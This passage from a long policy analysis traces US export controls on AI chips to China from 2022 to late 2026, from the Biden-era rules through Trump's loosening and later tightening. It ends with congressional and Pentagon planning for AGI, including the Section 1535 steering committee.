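The White House text of the speech does not mention AGI. It lists artificial intelligence as one of three kinds of computing technology, alongside microelectronics and quantum computing, and gives biotechnology and clean energy the same rank as computing. A listener could have agreed with the whole speech without having a view on whether AI would one day match human abilities.

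The change of doctrine makes particular sense for AI, however. If each generation of chips is three times as fast as the one before, a chip two generations old has a ninth of the speed of a new one. This is a serious handicap in a missile with room for one chip, but a data centre can make up for it by using nine old chips in place of each new one, and more electricity. The Carnegie Endowment reports that officials abandoned the old standard because they expected large numbers of older chips to match the computing power of new ones in training AI models.

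Chhabra also gives a historical reason unrelated to AI. He says that Western governments did not aim to keep the Soviet Union just two generations behind during the Cold War, and that the idea became popular only after 1991, when America had no major rival. Someone who thought China was preparing to fight the United States would have had reason to drop the idea, whatever they believed about AI.

A month after the speech, Sullivan began to describe the policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a small number of technologies. The two slogans do not quite fit together, since the largest possible lead could require strict controls on many technologies. A former senior official told Carnegie's researchers that the "small yard" slogan had meant too many things to too many people, even within the administration.

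### What the rule restricted and what it left out

The rule covered high-performance chips, equipment for making advanced chips in China, and goods for Chinese supercomputers. Exporters needed a licence, which the Commerce Department would normally refuse. Nvidia could no longer sell China its A100 and H100, then its flagship AI chips. Officials had told the company about the restrictions privately in August. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes several weeks of confusion between the first public disclosure on 1 September and the full rule.

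The rule had large gaps, some of which the administration closed over the next two years.

| Gap in October 2022 | Later change under Biden |
|---|---|
| Modified chips, such as Nvidia's A800 and H800 | Commerce banned them in October 2023 |
| Foreign facilities of companies with headquarters in China | Commerce covered them in October 2023 |
| High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to run fast | Commerce restricted it in December 2024 |
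| Many chip-making machines from the Netherlands and Japan | Both governments added controls from 2023, though fewer than Washington wanted |

The first gap came from a technical mistake. The thresholds depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed that connection and sold chips that were otherwise just as powerful. Sullivan concedes that the criterion made no sense.

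The administration could have applied the foreign direct product rule to the Dutch and Japanese machines from the start, as it did with chips, but chose not to. Sullivan wanted to persuade allies rather than coerce them, and he acknowledges that China got more equipment as a result. He also feared drastic Chinese retaliation, needed some cooperation from industry, and did not want a complete technology blockade.

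Buchanan says his own view was always "maximalist", so the rule fell well short of what the people most worried about compute wanted. The government settled for a smaller lead when a larger one would have required a serious quarrel with allies.

The US government did accept some losses. It imposed the controls before the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to anything, and although Nvidia's sales in China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, they fell from 21% to 13% of the company's revenue. China later restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, but Sullivan considered the restrictions manageable. These losses fell mostly on a few companies and hardly at all on American voters, as research on short-termism would predict for a precaution that succeeds.

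### What officials expected from AI

In 2022, Sullivan held an exercise in the White House Situation Room in which officials from several agencies explored how an AI arms race with China might unfold. According to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, the possibilities ranged from trade wars to real wars and included the arrival of AGI. The results remain classified. Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, a summary of the same reporting, adds that Sullivan acknowledged the participants had overlooked a significant possibility, that a later government might roll back the controls.

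The exercise is strong evidence that senior officials heard about AGI in the context of power between states. It is weaker evidence that they believed what they heard, because governments rehearse many events they consider unlikely, and there is no public record of how much time the participants spent on AGI or what they concluded. It is also unclear whether the exercise influenced the rule, since the senior committee had approved the basic strategy in 2021.

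Former officials interviewed for Carnegie's history later recalled an assessment that AI, quantum computing and biotechnology were close to revolutions that would bring disproportionate gains to the countries that mastered them first. This comes close to the dominance argument, although disproportionate gains need not be permanent and the claim was not about AI alone. The history also describes the controls as a tool for winning a race to AGI, but this is weaker evidence of what officials believed, because the footnote cites a consultancy's explanation of the term AGI rather than an interview.

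Sullivan has given two accounts that are hard to reconcile. In August 2025 he told The Cognitive Revolution that the controls were originally meant to deny a competitor something it could use for military and intelligence advantage, and that large language models then changed how officials thought about what to restrict. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), he says that he and his colleagues were convinced even before ChatGPT that AI would transform "basically everything" and that compute was central to leading in it. Both could be true if his staff believed this early and he came to agree gradually. But he gave the second account after AI had become much more important, when having predicted its importance would reflect well on him.

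He is more cautious on AGI than his staff. He considers its arrival within a few years a distinct possibility that a government should plan for, and says he took it seriously in office. He has also complained that strategists rarely work out how confident they are that AGI is near, even though the best policy might depend on their confidence.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that Biden's senior team was unusually blunt in private, and that officials said they calculated every move to keep China from winning in AI. Blunt private remarks are better evidence of what officials believed than a speech is. But the account paraphrases conversations from unspecified dates in Biden's presidency, so it may describe what officials believed by 2024 rather than when they wrote the rule.

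### Whether the long-run argument decided the matter

Buchanan denies that the policy rested on AGI and says the controls "don't need AGI assumptions". He says officials justified them by the use of advanced chips in nuclear weapons work and codebreaking, before even considering very powerful AI. He considers that justification entirely true and thinks the controls were overdue regardless of AGI.

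Chhabra, by contrast, says that developing language models was a big focus in 2022, but that nuclear modelling was "the easiest thing for people to understand". He adds that weapons designers do use such chips, though not on a scale that export controls would really affect. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, estimated that perhaps 1% or 2% of the chips go directly to such uses.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that Chinese buyers want 100,000 advanced chips and that weapons designers need 1,000 of them. A ban that stops 90% of sales still lets 10,000 through. If the weapons designers have priority, they get all the chips they need, while everyone else gets 9,000 of the 99,000 they wanted. Such a ban is close to useless against nuclear modelling, which needs few chips, but it can do a lot of damage to a company that needs many to train a large AI model. The nuclear justification was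 true, but it cannot explain why officials thought such a broad rule would work.

This does not mean that concern about AGI explains the controls. A government could want to limit China's AI because it expects cyberattacks, intelligence analysis or better weapons within five years, without expecting anyone to gain permanent dominance. Pentagon officials were worried at the time that China's armed forces were catching up. Officials could support the controls for any of at least three reasons: weapons and codebreaking, near-term military uses of AI, and the long-run value of a lead.

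That makes the controls a robust policy, and Buchanan describes them in almost those words. Suppose the controls do 10 units of harm to the country through lost sales and goodwill. A general who values their immediate military effect at 12 supports them. So does an adviser who values the immediate effect at only 4 but forecasts a 10% chance that the controls will prevent a loss of 100, which brings the total expected benefit to 14. An observer would see two votes in favour, but without the forecast only the general would have voted yes.

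In 2022, the people who resembled the adviser in this example wrote the plan. Its other supporters might have approved something similar if someone else had drafted it, but it is not obvious who would have. Commerce and the Treasury wanted less restriction, and the first Trump administration had mostly targeted particular companies and the most advanced manufacturing machines. Restrictions on China's chip industry would probably have tightened even without arguments about the future of AI, because that work began during the transition and several agencies supported it. Without those arguments, a near-total ban on flagship AI chips in 2022 seems much less likely.

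The timing had two further causes. Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. Then Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan on 2 August, and China responded with a week of military exercises and missile launches around the island. One official told Carnegie's researchers that this "enabled us to pull the trigger". Officials told The Wire China that the controls were already well under way and were not a response to the exercises. The sequence closely resembles Kingdon's policy window, although the event that opened the window had nothing to do with AI.

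The controls depended mainly on officials believing that AI would keep improving with compute and that the improvement would be important for national security. This forecast is narrower than the dominance argument, because officials could accept it without believing that the leader would gain permanent power over every other state. Some of them may have believed that too, but nothing in the public record shows the government making a choice that only this belief could justify.

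### The criticism of a donor-funded network

CSET began in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation has long funded work on the risks of advanced AI. In 2023 Politico described the think tanks and government fellowships it supported as a billionaire-backed network that had gained great influence over AI policy in Washington. The same criticism of the chip controls is that a few donors with unusual beliefs about the future paid for the research, and that the researchers then entered government and put it into effect while voters knew little about the reasons.

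The facts support part of this. Three of the five people had written for CSET, a fourth had run it, and the administration developed the controls in relative secrecy. Officials also emphasised the justification that was easiest to understand. Chhabra's later move to Anthropic, which lobbies for export controls, gives critics another reason to be suspicious.

There are good replies to this objection. The group had published its case for controls before entering government, so anyone could read it. The commission that made a similar recommendation in 2021 worked for Congress. The Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department supported strict controls, and members of both parties in Congress welcomed the rule and asked for more. CSET's publications on AI and power also differed, and its *National Power After AI* argued that the country with the best technology might not be the one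 that benefits most. Companies with billions of dollars at stake were lobbying against the controls.

Philanthropic donors probably had their effect before 2021, by paying people to study an obscure supply chain when few officials cared about it. Their funding helps explain why a detailed plan existed when Sullivan wanted one, but not why he, Biden and several departments accepted it. Those officials had reasons that did not depend on the donors' view of AI.

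### A policy without a plan for reversal

Sullivan told The Wire China that he had expected Trump to keep the controls, because Trump's first administration had pioneered this kind of restriction. He was surprised when the new administration began to loosen some of them in 2025. His Situation Room exercise had covered wars and AGI but not an ordinary change of policy after an election.

Commerce could issue the rule without a vote in Congress, which spared the officials behind it a long public fight, but a later administration could also amend it without a vote. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls for Commerce, was short of money. Buchanan thinks the best argument against his policy is the government's limited ability to enforce the rule, though he does not accept that argument.

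A related weakness of robust policies is that people who support them for different reasons may stop agreeing when circumstances change. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argues that without a clear path to superintelligence, strict controls may fail while shutting American companies out of the world's largest chip market. Later progress has disproved the essay's claim that AI had reached a plateau, but its conditional argument is still a reasonable challenge to Buchanan. If a control brings small immediate benefits and large losses in sales, an official who gives little weight to the long-run argument may decide that the control is no longer worthwhile.

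For someone who accepts the long-run argument, a reversal is a serious loss. In the earlier example, where the follower's compute doubles every year instead of quadrupling, three years of controls leave it with 8 units to the leader's 64. If the controls then end and both countries' compute grows at the same pace, the follower stays 18 months behind instead of falling further back. Buchanan similarly says of the actual policy that a lead in compute can at most provide time, and that the United States would get no credit for building a lead if it failed to use that time to put AI to work in its own military and intelligence agencies.

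## How the chip controls were loosened and tightened, 2025 to 2026

Between January 2025 and December 2026, the US government issued limits on AI chip sales to most of the world, abandoned them before companies had to comply, let Nvidia sell powerful chips to China, and then began to close off China's access again. Both sides had long-run arguments. Supporters of strict controls wanted to keep computing power from China, while Nvidia and some of President Trump's advisers wanted China and the rest of the world to keep depending on American chips.

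### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration announced its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. According to Winter-Levy (2025), in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread*, officials worried that Chinese institutions were renting advanced chips from foreign data centres, or building their own abroad through shell companies. This could happen almost anywhere, so the rule covered the whole world and divided it into three groups:

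- Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost without limit.
- Most other countries could each import about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, or twice as many if they reached an agreement with Washington.
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained almost completely cut off.

The limit for the middle group was 790 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates this to roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 15,800 units per chip.

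Large American cloud companies could build data centres abroad under a single authorisation if they kept at least half of their advanced chips in the United States, at least three quarters in the United States and allied countries combined, and no more than 7% in any other country. A company with a million chips could place up to 250,000 outside the United States and its allies, but no more than 70,000 in the United Arab Emirates, for example. The rule also restricted exports of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, but no model had yet reached the threshold for control, and open models were exempt.

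In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier AI in the United States and closely allied countries. This was close to an official policy of strategic centralisation. But the bureau listed the dangers as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and an official could worry about these without expecting anyone to gain lasting power over other states. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the rule as a compromise between controlling AI, promoting American exports and using those exports as leverage.

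Nvidia and the software company Oracle lobbied hard against the rule, arguing that countries in the middle group would turn to Chinese suppliers. Officials had discussed this possibility at length and replied that China was still smuggling and stockpiling Western chips for its own use, so it had few to export. Amodei and Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, publicly supported the rule.

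### A repeal without a replacement

Trump's Commerce Department cancelled the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives as the main reasons that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class. The second reason had some merit, because the rule's middle group of countries included India and many NATO members.

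On the same day, the bureau warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend AI chips. The two decisions made American chips easier to buy and Chinese chips riskier to use.

The department promised a replacement, which might become part of tariff negotiations, according to Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded*. Later proposals would have complicated chip imports even for traditional allies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change*. Nothing took effect until November 2026.

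Biden's officials had no further election to face when they issued the rule, which made it easier to impose costs on powerful companies. It also meant they had to rely on their political opponents to carry out the rule.

### The case for keeping China dependent

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued that America would protect its power better by selling chips than by withholding them. Their argument has four steps:

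1. Chinese companies will run AI on somebody's chips, and if they can't buy Nvidia's they will buy Huawei's.
2. Those sales give Huawei money and experience, and programmers start writing their software for its chips.
3. Once Huawei can make enough chips, it sells them to other countries too, especially those that resent American restrictions.
4. The country that supplies most of the world's AI technology sets the standards, earns the profits and gains influence over its customers.

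This is also a long-run argument about power between states, but here power comes from being the supplier others depend on, so it matters less who builds AGI first. The administration's *AI Action Plan* contains the last step of the argument almost word for word: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards". In April 2026, Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

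Supporters of denying China chips reply that it will build its own chip industry whatever America sells, as NSC staff had argued in 2022. Sales would then add to China's computing power without making it more dependent on America. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) reports that six senators introduced a bill in December 2025 to block sales of better chips to China for 30 months. One of them, Pete Ricketts, attributed America's lead in AI largely to its dominance in compute. If he is right, selling chips to China narrows that lead.

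The two sides disagree mainly about how much sales would slow Huawei and how soon AI will matter. Suppose Chinese companies make 2 units of chips in the first year and double their output every year if America sells nothing. If America sells 4 units a year, the loss of customers might slow their growth to 50% a year, or it might make no difference. China would obtain this many new chips each year:

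| Year | No American sales | Sales that slow Chinese industry | Sales that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 8.5 | 12 |
| 4 | 16 | 10.75 | 20 |
| 5 | 32 | 14.1 | 36 |

In the middle case, sales give China more chips for three years and fewer from the fourth. Someone who expects the decisive advances in AI within three years should oppose the sales even if Huang is right about Huawei, while someone who expects a slow transition could support them. In the last column, the sales help China every year.

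In August 2025 Sacks wrote on X that the predicted rapid take-off to AGI was not happening, and that the leading models had similar abilities instead of one pulling away. He had clearly heard the dominance argument, but he rejected its first steps.

His and Huang's position also has a practical difficulty. The chips have to be good enough for Chinese customers to prefer them to Huawei's, but the better they are, the more they help Chinese labs train models. Huang said in December 2025 that China would no longer accept degraded chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025).

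### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China, keeping it just below the American limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for it, which stopped sales, but in July it decided to allow them again. In August, Trump said that Nvidia and its competitor AMD had agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from sales of such chips to China in return for approval. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, and in December, after meeting Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Senator Mike Rounds said that the company was selling no chips in China.

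The H200 is far more powerful. Trump said in December 2025, after meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, that he would allow its sale to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Until then, officials had been expected to refuse applications. Now they would consider each one for chips below 21,000 units of processing performance, if the exporter certified that:

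- Total shipments to China would be at most half of the number of the same chip shipped to customers in the United States.
- The sales would not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- The Chinese buyer would screen anyone who used the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory would test samples from every shipment.

The government also charged a 25% tariff, which it could collect because the chips were made in Taiwan and passed through the United States on their way to China.

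Neither long-run argument explains this charge. A payment does not reduce any danger the H200 poses to American security, and a higher price makes it harder to keep customers away from Huawei by selling them the chip. The charge makes more sense if the government saw access to American chips as something it could sell.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the policy by saying it would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports. The rule has a more modest aim, to keep China's advanced computing from overtaking America's in ways that harm national security. In 2022, Sullivan had wanted the largest possible lead. By late 2026, Nvidia had released two newer generations of chips, Blackwell and Rubin, both still banned. The H200 was then about as far behind the newest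 chips as the ones Washington had been willing to sell before Sullivan changed the standard.

The US government approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the Chinese government then held up most of the deliveries. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Even if all ten buyers had received that many, the total would be a sixth of the number in storage. The stored chips were also twelve times as many as the Diffusion Rule would normally have let India import through 2027.

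Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. That was about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. On 17 November the company said it had stopped shipping the chips, and gave no reason.

### Huawei, smuggling and the gap between models

Beijing's restrictions are strong evidence against the case for selling, because Chinese companies can't become dependent on chips that their government keeps out. Huang's supporters could answer that Beijing learned from the 2022 controls not to rely on America. If so, selling the H200 three years later could do little to undo the damage.

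The evidence on Chinese output is thin. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them within China. In January of that year, Winter-Levy wrote that Huawei did not appear to have built any data centres abroad with its own advanced chips. Huawei had therefore hardly begun to take over foreign markets, which is the third step of Huang's argument. Investors did expect the industry to grow. Shares in the chip designer Moore Threads rose 500% on their first day of trading in December 2025, and those of its competitor Cambricon had risen 144% in a year. But share prices reflect what buyers hope for, and Beijing would have supported these companies even without American controls.

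Both sides can cite the evidence on smuggling. It shows that the controls leak, but also that Chinese companies want American chips enough to break the law for them, which would be odd if Huawei's were nearly as good and easy to get. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that a recent study found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. American officials had already claimed that the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot were using such chips.

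In late 2026, the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones. Huang takes China's progress as a sign that restrictions don't work. But if Chinese labs had smuggled or rented the restricted chips, the small gap is weak evidence of how far behind they would be under controls that worked. Buyers' reactions to new restrictions are better evidence. When Washington moved against renting in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that it "sets everyone back in China". He had a reason to complain, but he would also know how much Tencent relied on foreign data centres.

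### Renting chips abroad

An American rule from October 2023 forbade sending advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but it did not expressly mention renting out the chips' computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and much of the computing power went to Chinese customers, according to *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026). The Diffusion Rule would have limited how many chips these countries could import, but its repeal left the gap open.

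On 31 May 2026, the bureau issued guidance confirming that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence to buy advanced chips, wherever they operate (CM Trade Law, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). A much broader rule took effect on 19 November. It requires data centres anywhere in the world to get permission before using American chips to give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of processing performance, the equivalent of about 760 H100s.

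National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the remote-access rule adds up capacity across linked data centres, so a provider can't avoid it by splitting a job between buildings. The rule also applies to chips already installed. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that companies already renting to Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, and that the rule covers training a model on a Chinese company's behalf. The document that issued the rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule and introduced licence requirements for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

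The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), uses "super intelligence (SI) chips" as a new label for the hardware that officials used to call AI chips. It doesn't mention lasting power over other states or machines that exceed human abilities, so the label is poor evidence that officials had accepted the dominance argument.

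The bureau also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to act. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as a sign that the agencies were divided. The Treasury had reversed its position, having been the most vocal critic of the controls in 2022. The rule may also be open to legal challenge, because the bureau had advised that renting out computing power was not an export and had supported a bill to extend its authority.

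### The Senate hearing and the defence bill

The US government investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of Nvidia, on suspicion of helping Chinese companies evade export controls.

On 3 December, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly broken the law, and said it had found no proof against Megaspeed. IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'* adds that he first suspected diversion around 2025, although he had learned of the Megaspeed investigation in 2024. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that he also told the senators he had only recently come to understand the company's geopolitical role.

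Senators also asked Huang about his access to the president. He said he had attended a $1 million dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He also confirmed a $25 million donation towards Trump's White House ballroom. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* notes that the donation came a couple of months before the administration allowed H200 sales, and that Trump holds millions of dollars of Nvidia stock. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently and denies any conflict of interest. The donation may have bought influence, but the order of events would look the same if Trump had already wanted a trade deal that included chips.

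Congress was meanwhile preparing to put three measures into the annual defence bill:

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would block sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months and limit Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad.
- **The Chip Security Act** would require a way to track advanced chips after export.
- **The Match Act** would have American officials press allies to stop selling China chip-making machines, and then extend American controls to foreign companies.

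Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, approved all three shortly before the hearing began. His was the last approval they needed to enter the defence bill, so Huang's testimony cannot have secured that approval. Congress had not published or voted on the final text by 4 December, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

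In 2025, Nvidia had successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence bill. The act would have given American customers first claim on advanced chips. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, told Huang at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. Nvidia also changed its position on tracking. An industry group it belongs to had called tracking untested and perhaps infeasible, but three days before the hearing Nvidia said it would require some foreign customers to install software that can track the chips.

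Many legislators had wanted tougher controls before the scandal. In January 2026, a House committee approved an early version of the AI Overwatch Act by 42 to 2, despite Sacks's opposition, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). In November, the Democrats won control of Congress and the scandal broke. Sponsors from both parties used the scandal to demand that the final defence bill include their measures. This fits Kingdon's account of a focusing event well, because the proposals were ready and an embarrassing story about a chief executive improved their chances more than any new forecast about AI had.

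### Beliefs, bargaining and access to the president

Senior officials in both administrations heard long-run arguments about AI, but the arguments differed. Biden's staff had focused on denying China compute. Trump heard the dependence argument directly from Huang, who had a lot of money at stake, and the case for denial from members of his own party.

Trump's own beliefs are harder to establish. Kessler and the *AI Action Plan* endorsed the idea that a large American ecosystem brings lasting influence, and Sacks's post suggests that he sincerely doubted a fast transition to AGI. Yet Trump repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell and Rubin chips from China. Someone fully committed to the dependence argument would have wanted to sell those too, since they would compete best with Huawei's, while expecting a short race to decisive power would have been a reason to refuse to sell the H200. The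 administration's compromise is consistent with believing that compute matters somewhat and with wanting to have something left to offer.

Trade bargaining explains the loosening better than a change in beliefs about AI does. The administration restricted the H20 and reversed itself within three months, and the technology did not change enough in that time to justify both decisions. In November 2025, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, the administration began a one-year suspension of a rule on affiliates of companies under American restrictions, while China suspended limits on rare earth exports. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) links the two suspensions to the negotiations. Trump announced the H200 sales in December.

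Lobbying also had an effect, though Nvidia never won permission to sell China its best chips. Huang would have wanted to sell there regardless of his argument about dependence, but that argument gave officials a national security reason to approve sales they might otherwise have had to defend as good for one company. Without it, Trump would probably still have been willing to trade chips for concessions, but fewer of his advisers might have supported him.

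Trade bargaining explains the 2026 tightening less well. The bureau released the remote-access rule days before Trump was due to meet Xi, when a concession might have been more useful. The scandal may have helped the rule's supporters prevail over other agencies, but it cannot explain the May guidance. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House had also added provisions on foreign data centres to the AI Overwatch Act, although it had not endorsed the bill. Renting made it easy to avoid the existing ban on selling China the best chips, and officials probably also wanted to close that gap, which requires no view on AGI.

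Most of these decisions did not last. The Diffusion Rule never applied to anyone, and the H200 trade ended, at least for a while, ten months after the rule that permitted it. But the ban on selling China the most advanced chips has lasted since 2022, under two presidents who justified their policies differently. If Congress passes the AI Overwatch Act, a president will no longer be able to lift that ban alone, but the act guarantees the ban for only 18 months.

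## American planning for AGI in Congress, the Pentagon and the White House

Besides controlling exports, a government that expected AGI to change the balance of power would have to decide whether to build AGI itself, how to stop rivals from stealing it, and how its own armed forces would use it. Between late 2024 and late 2026, American politicians and officials studied these questions and made statements about them. They committed little money, and most of their binding rules apply to government agencies rather than AI companies.

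### A "Manhattan Project" for AGI

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on relations with China, and congressional leaders appoint its twelve members. In November 2024 its annual report recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which the commission defined as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The commission also wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

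Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. His claim is close to the dominance argument, although such a shift need not be permanent.

The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission's report contained almost no evidence that China's government was racing to build AGI. The report also gave no design, budget or completion date for AGI. In 1941 the MAUD Committee had offered all three for the atomic bomb, and Roosevelt's advisers acted on its report within months. Nobody could have written an equivalent report about AGI in 2024, because researchers disagreed about what building it would require.

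Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang took the dominance argument seriously but raised another objection. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they warned that China would notice such a project and might sabotage it before it succeeded. This is the preventive motive that Fearon described, with China as the declining state. American companies are building enormous data centres anyway, as a supporter could reply, but a government programme with the declared aim of reaching AGI first would make American intentions much harder to explain away.

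Congress did not create the programme. In its next annual report, in November 2025, the commission left the race to AGI out of its main recommendations and proposed a national goal for quantum computing. That month Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that he compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It is meant to apply AI to scientific research using government data and supercomputers, so it resembles the commission's proposal mainly in being compared to the Manhattan Project.

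A weaker version of the idea reappeared in June 2026. Representative Pat Harrigan offered an amendment to the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), under which the Pentagon would assess the value of a centralised, highly secure project to develop AGI. The assessment would cover the project's size, location, chain of command and protection against Chinese spies. Harrigan also wanted the Pentagon to:

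- define several tiers of AGI, to guide intelligence collection and purchasing;
- run war games about AGI and write plans for a crisis;
- work out how to keep AGI from spreading, drawing on the rules for nuclear secrets;
- teach all generals and admirals about progress towards AGI.

Harrigan's definition of AGI includes the ability to improve itself, which is the starting point of the dominance argument. His amendment is the clearest sign that someone in Congress had thought through what a state project would involve. Yet in the 19 months after the commission's report, the proposal had shrunk from funding a project to assessing whether one would be worthwhile.

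### From Rounds's bill to Section 1535

Senator Mike Rounds had more success with a smaller request, an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee at the Pentagon. He introduced a bill to create it, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), on 31 July 2025. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* reported that the compromise defence bill released by House and Senate negotiators in December included a revised version. The revised version became law on 18 December as Section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal 2026.

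| | Rounds's bill | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
| Resources to consider | Includes purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees | Funding, personnel and infrastructure in broad terms |
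| Human control | Ethical and policy guardrails | Adds technical guardrails and ways for people to override AI |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |

The negotiators kept AGI as the subject but removed the parts most likely to lead to spending. A purchase commitment, for example, would let the Pentagon promise to buy a system before anyone had built it, which could help a company raise money. Without a definition, the committee can also decide what counts as AGI.

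AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) gives the text of the law, which names thirteen officials to the committee. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are co-chairs. The other members are the second-ranking officers of the five armed services and the National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries for purchasing, research, intelligence and finance, and the head of the Pentagon's AI office. The secretary of defense can add others. The list omits the under secretary for policy, whose office handles strategy towards other countries.

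The committee has six duties:

1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that now exists, including AGI.
2. Forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, over several time horizons.
3. Assess how adversaries might use AI, including whether they are pursuing AGI.
4. Analyse how advanced AI would affect military commanders and networks.
5. Develop a strategy for adopting it, with measurable goals and safeguards for human decisions.
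6. Analyse the threat from adversaries' advanced AI and develop ways to counter it.

Congress thus made some of the country's most senior officers responsible for a technology that does not yet exist, which is unusual. But none of the six duties requires them to judge whether the first country to build AGI would gain lasting power over the rest. They could raise that question under the third or sixth duty, or they could consider only drones and cyberattacks.

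### Whether the committee has met

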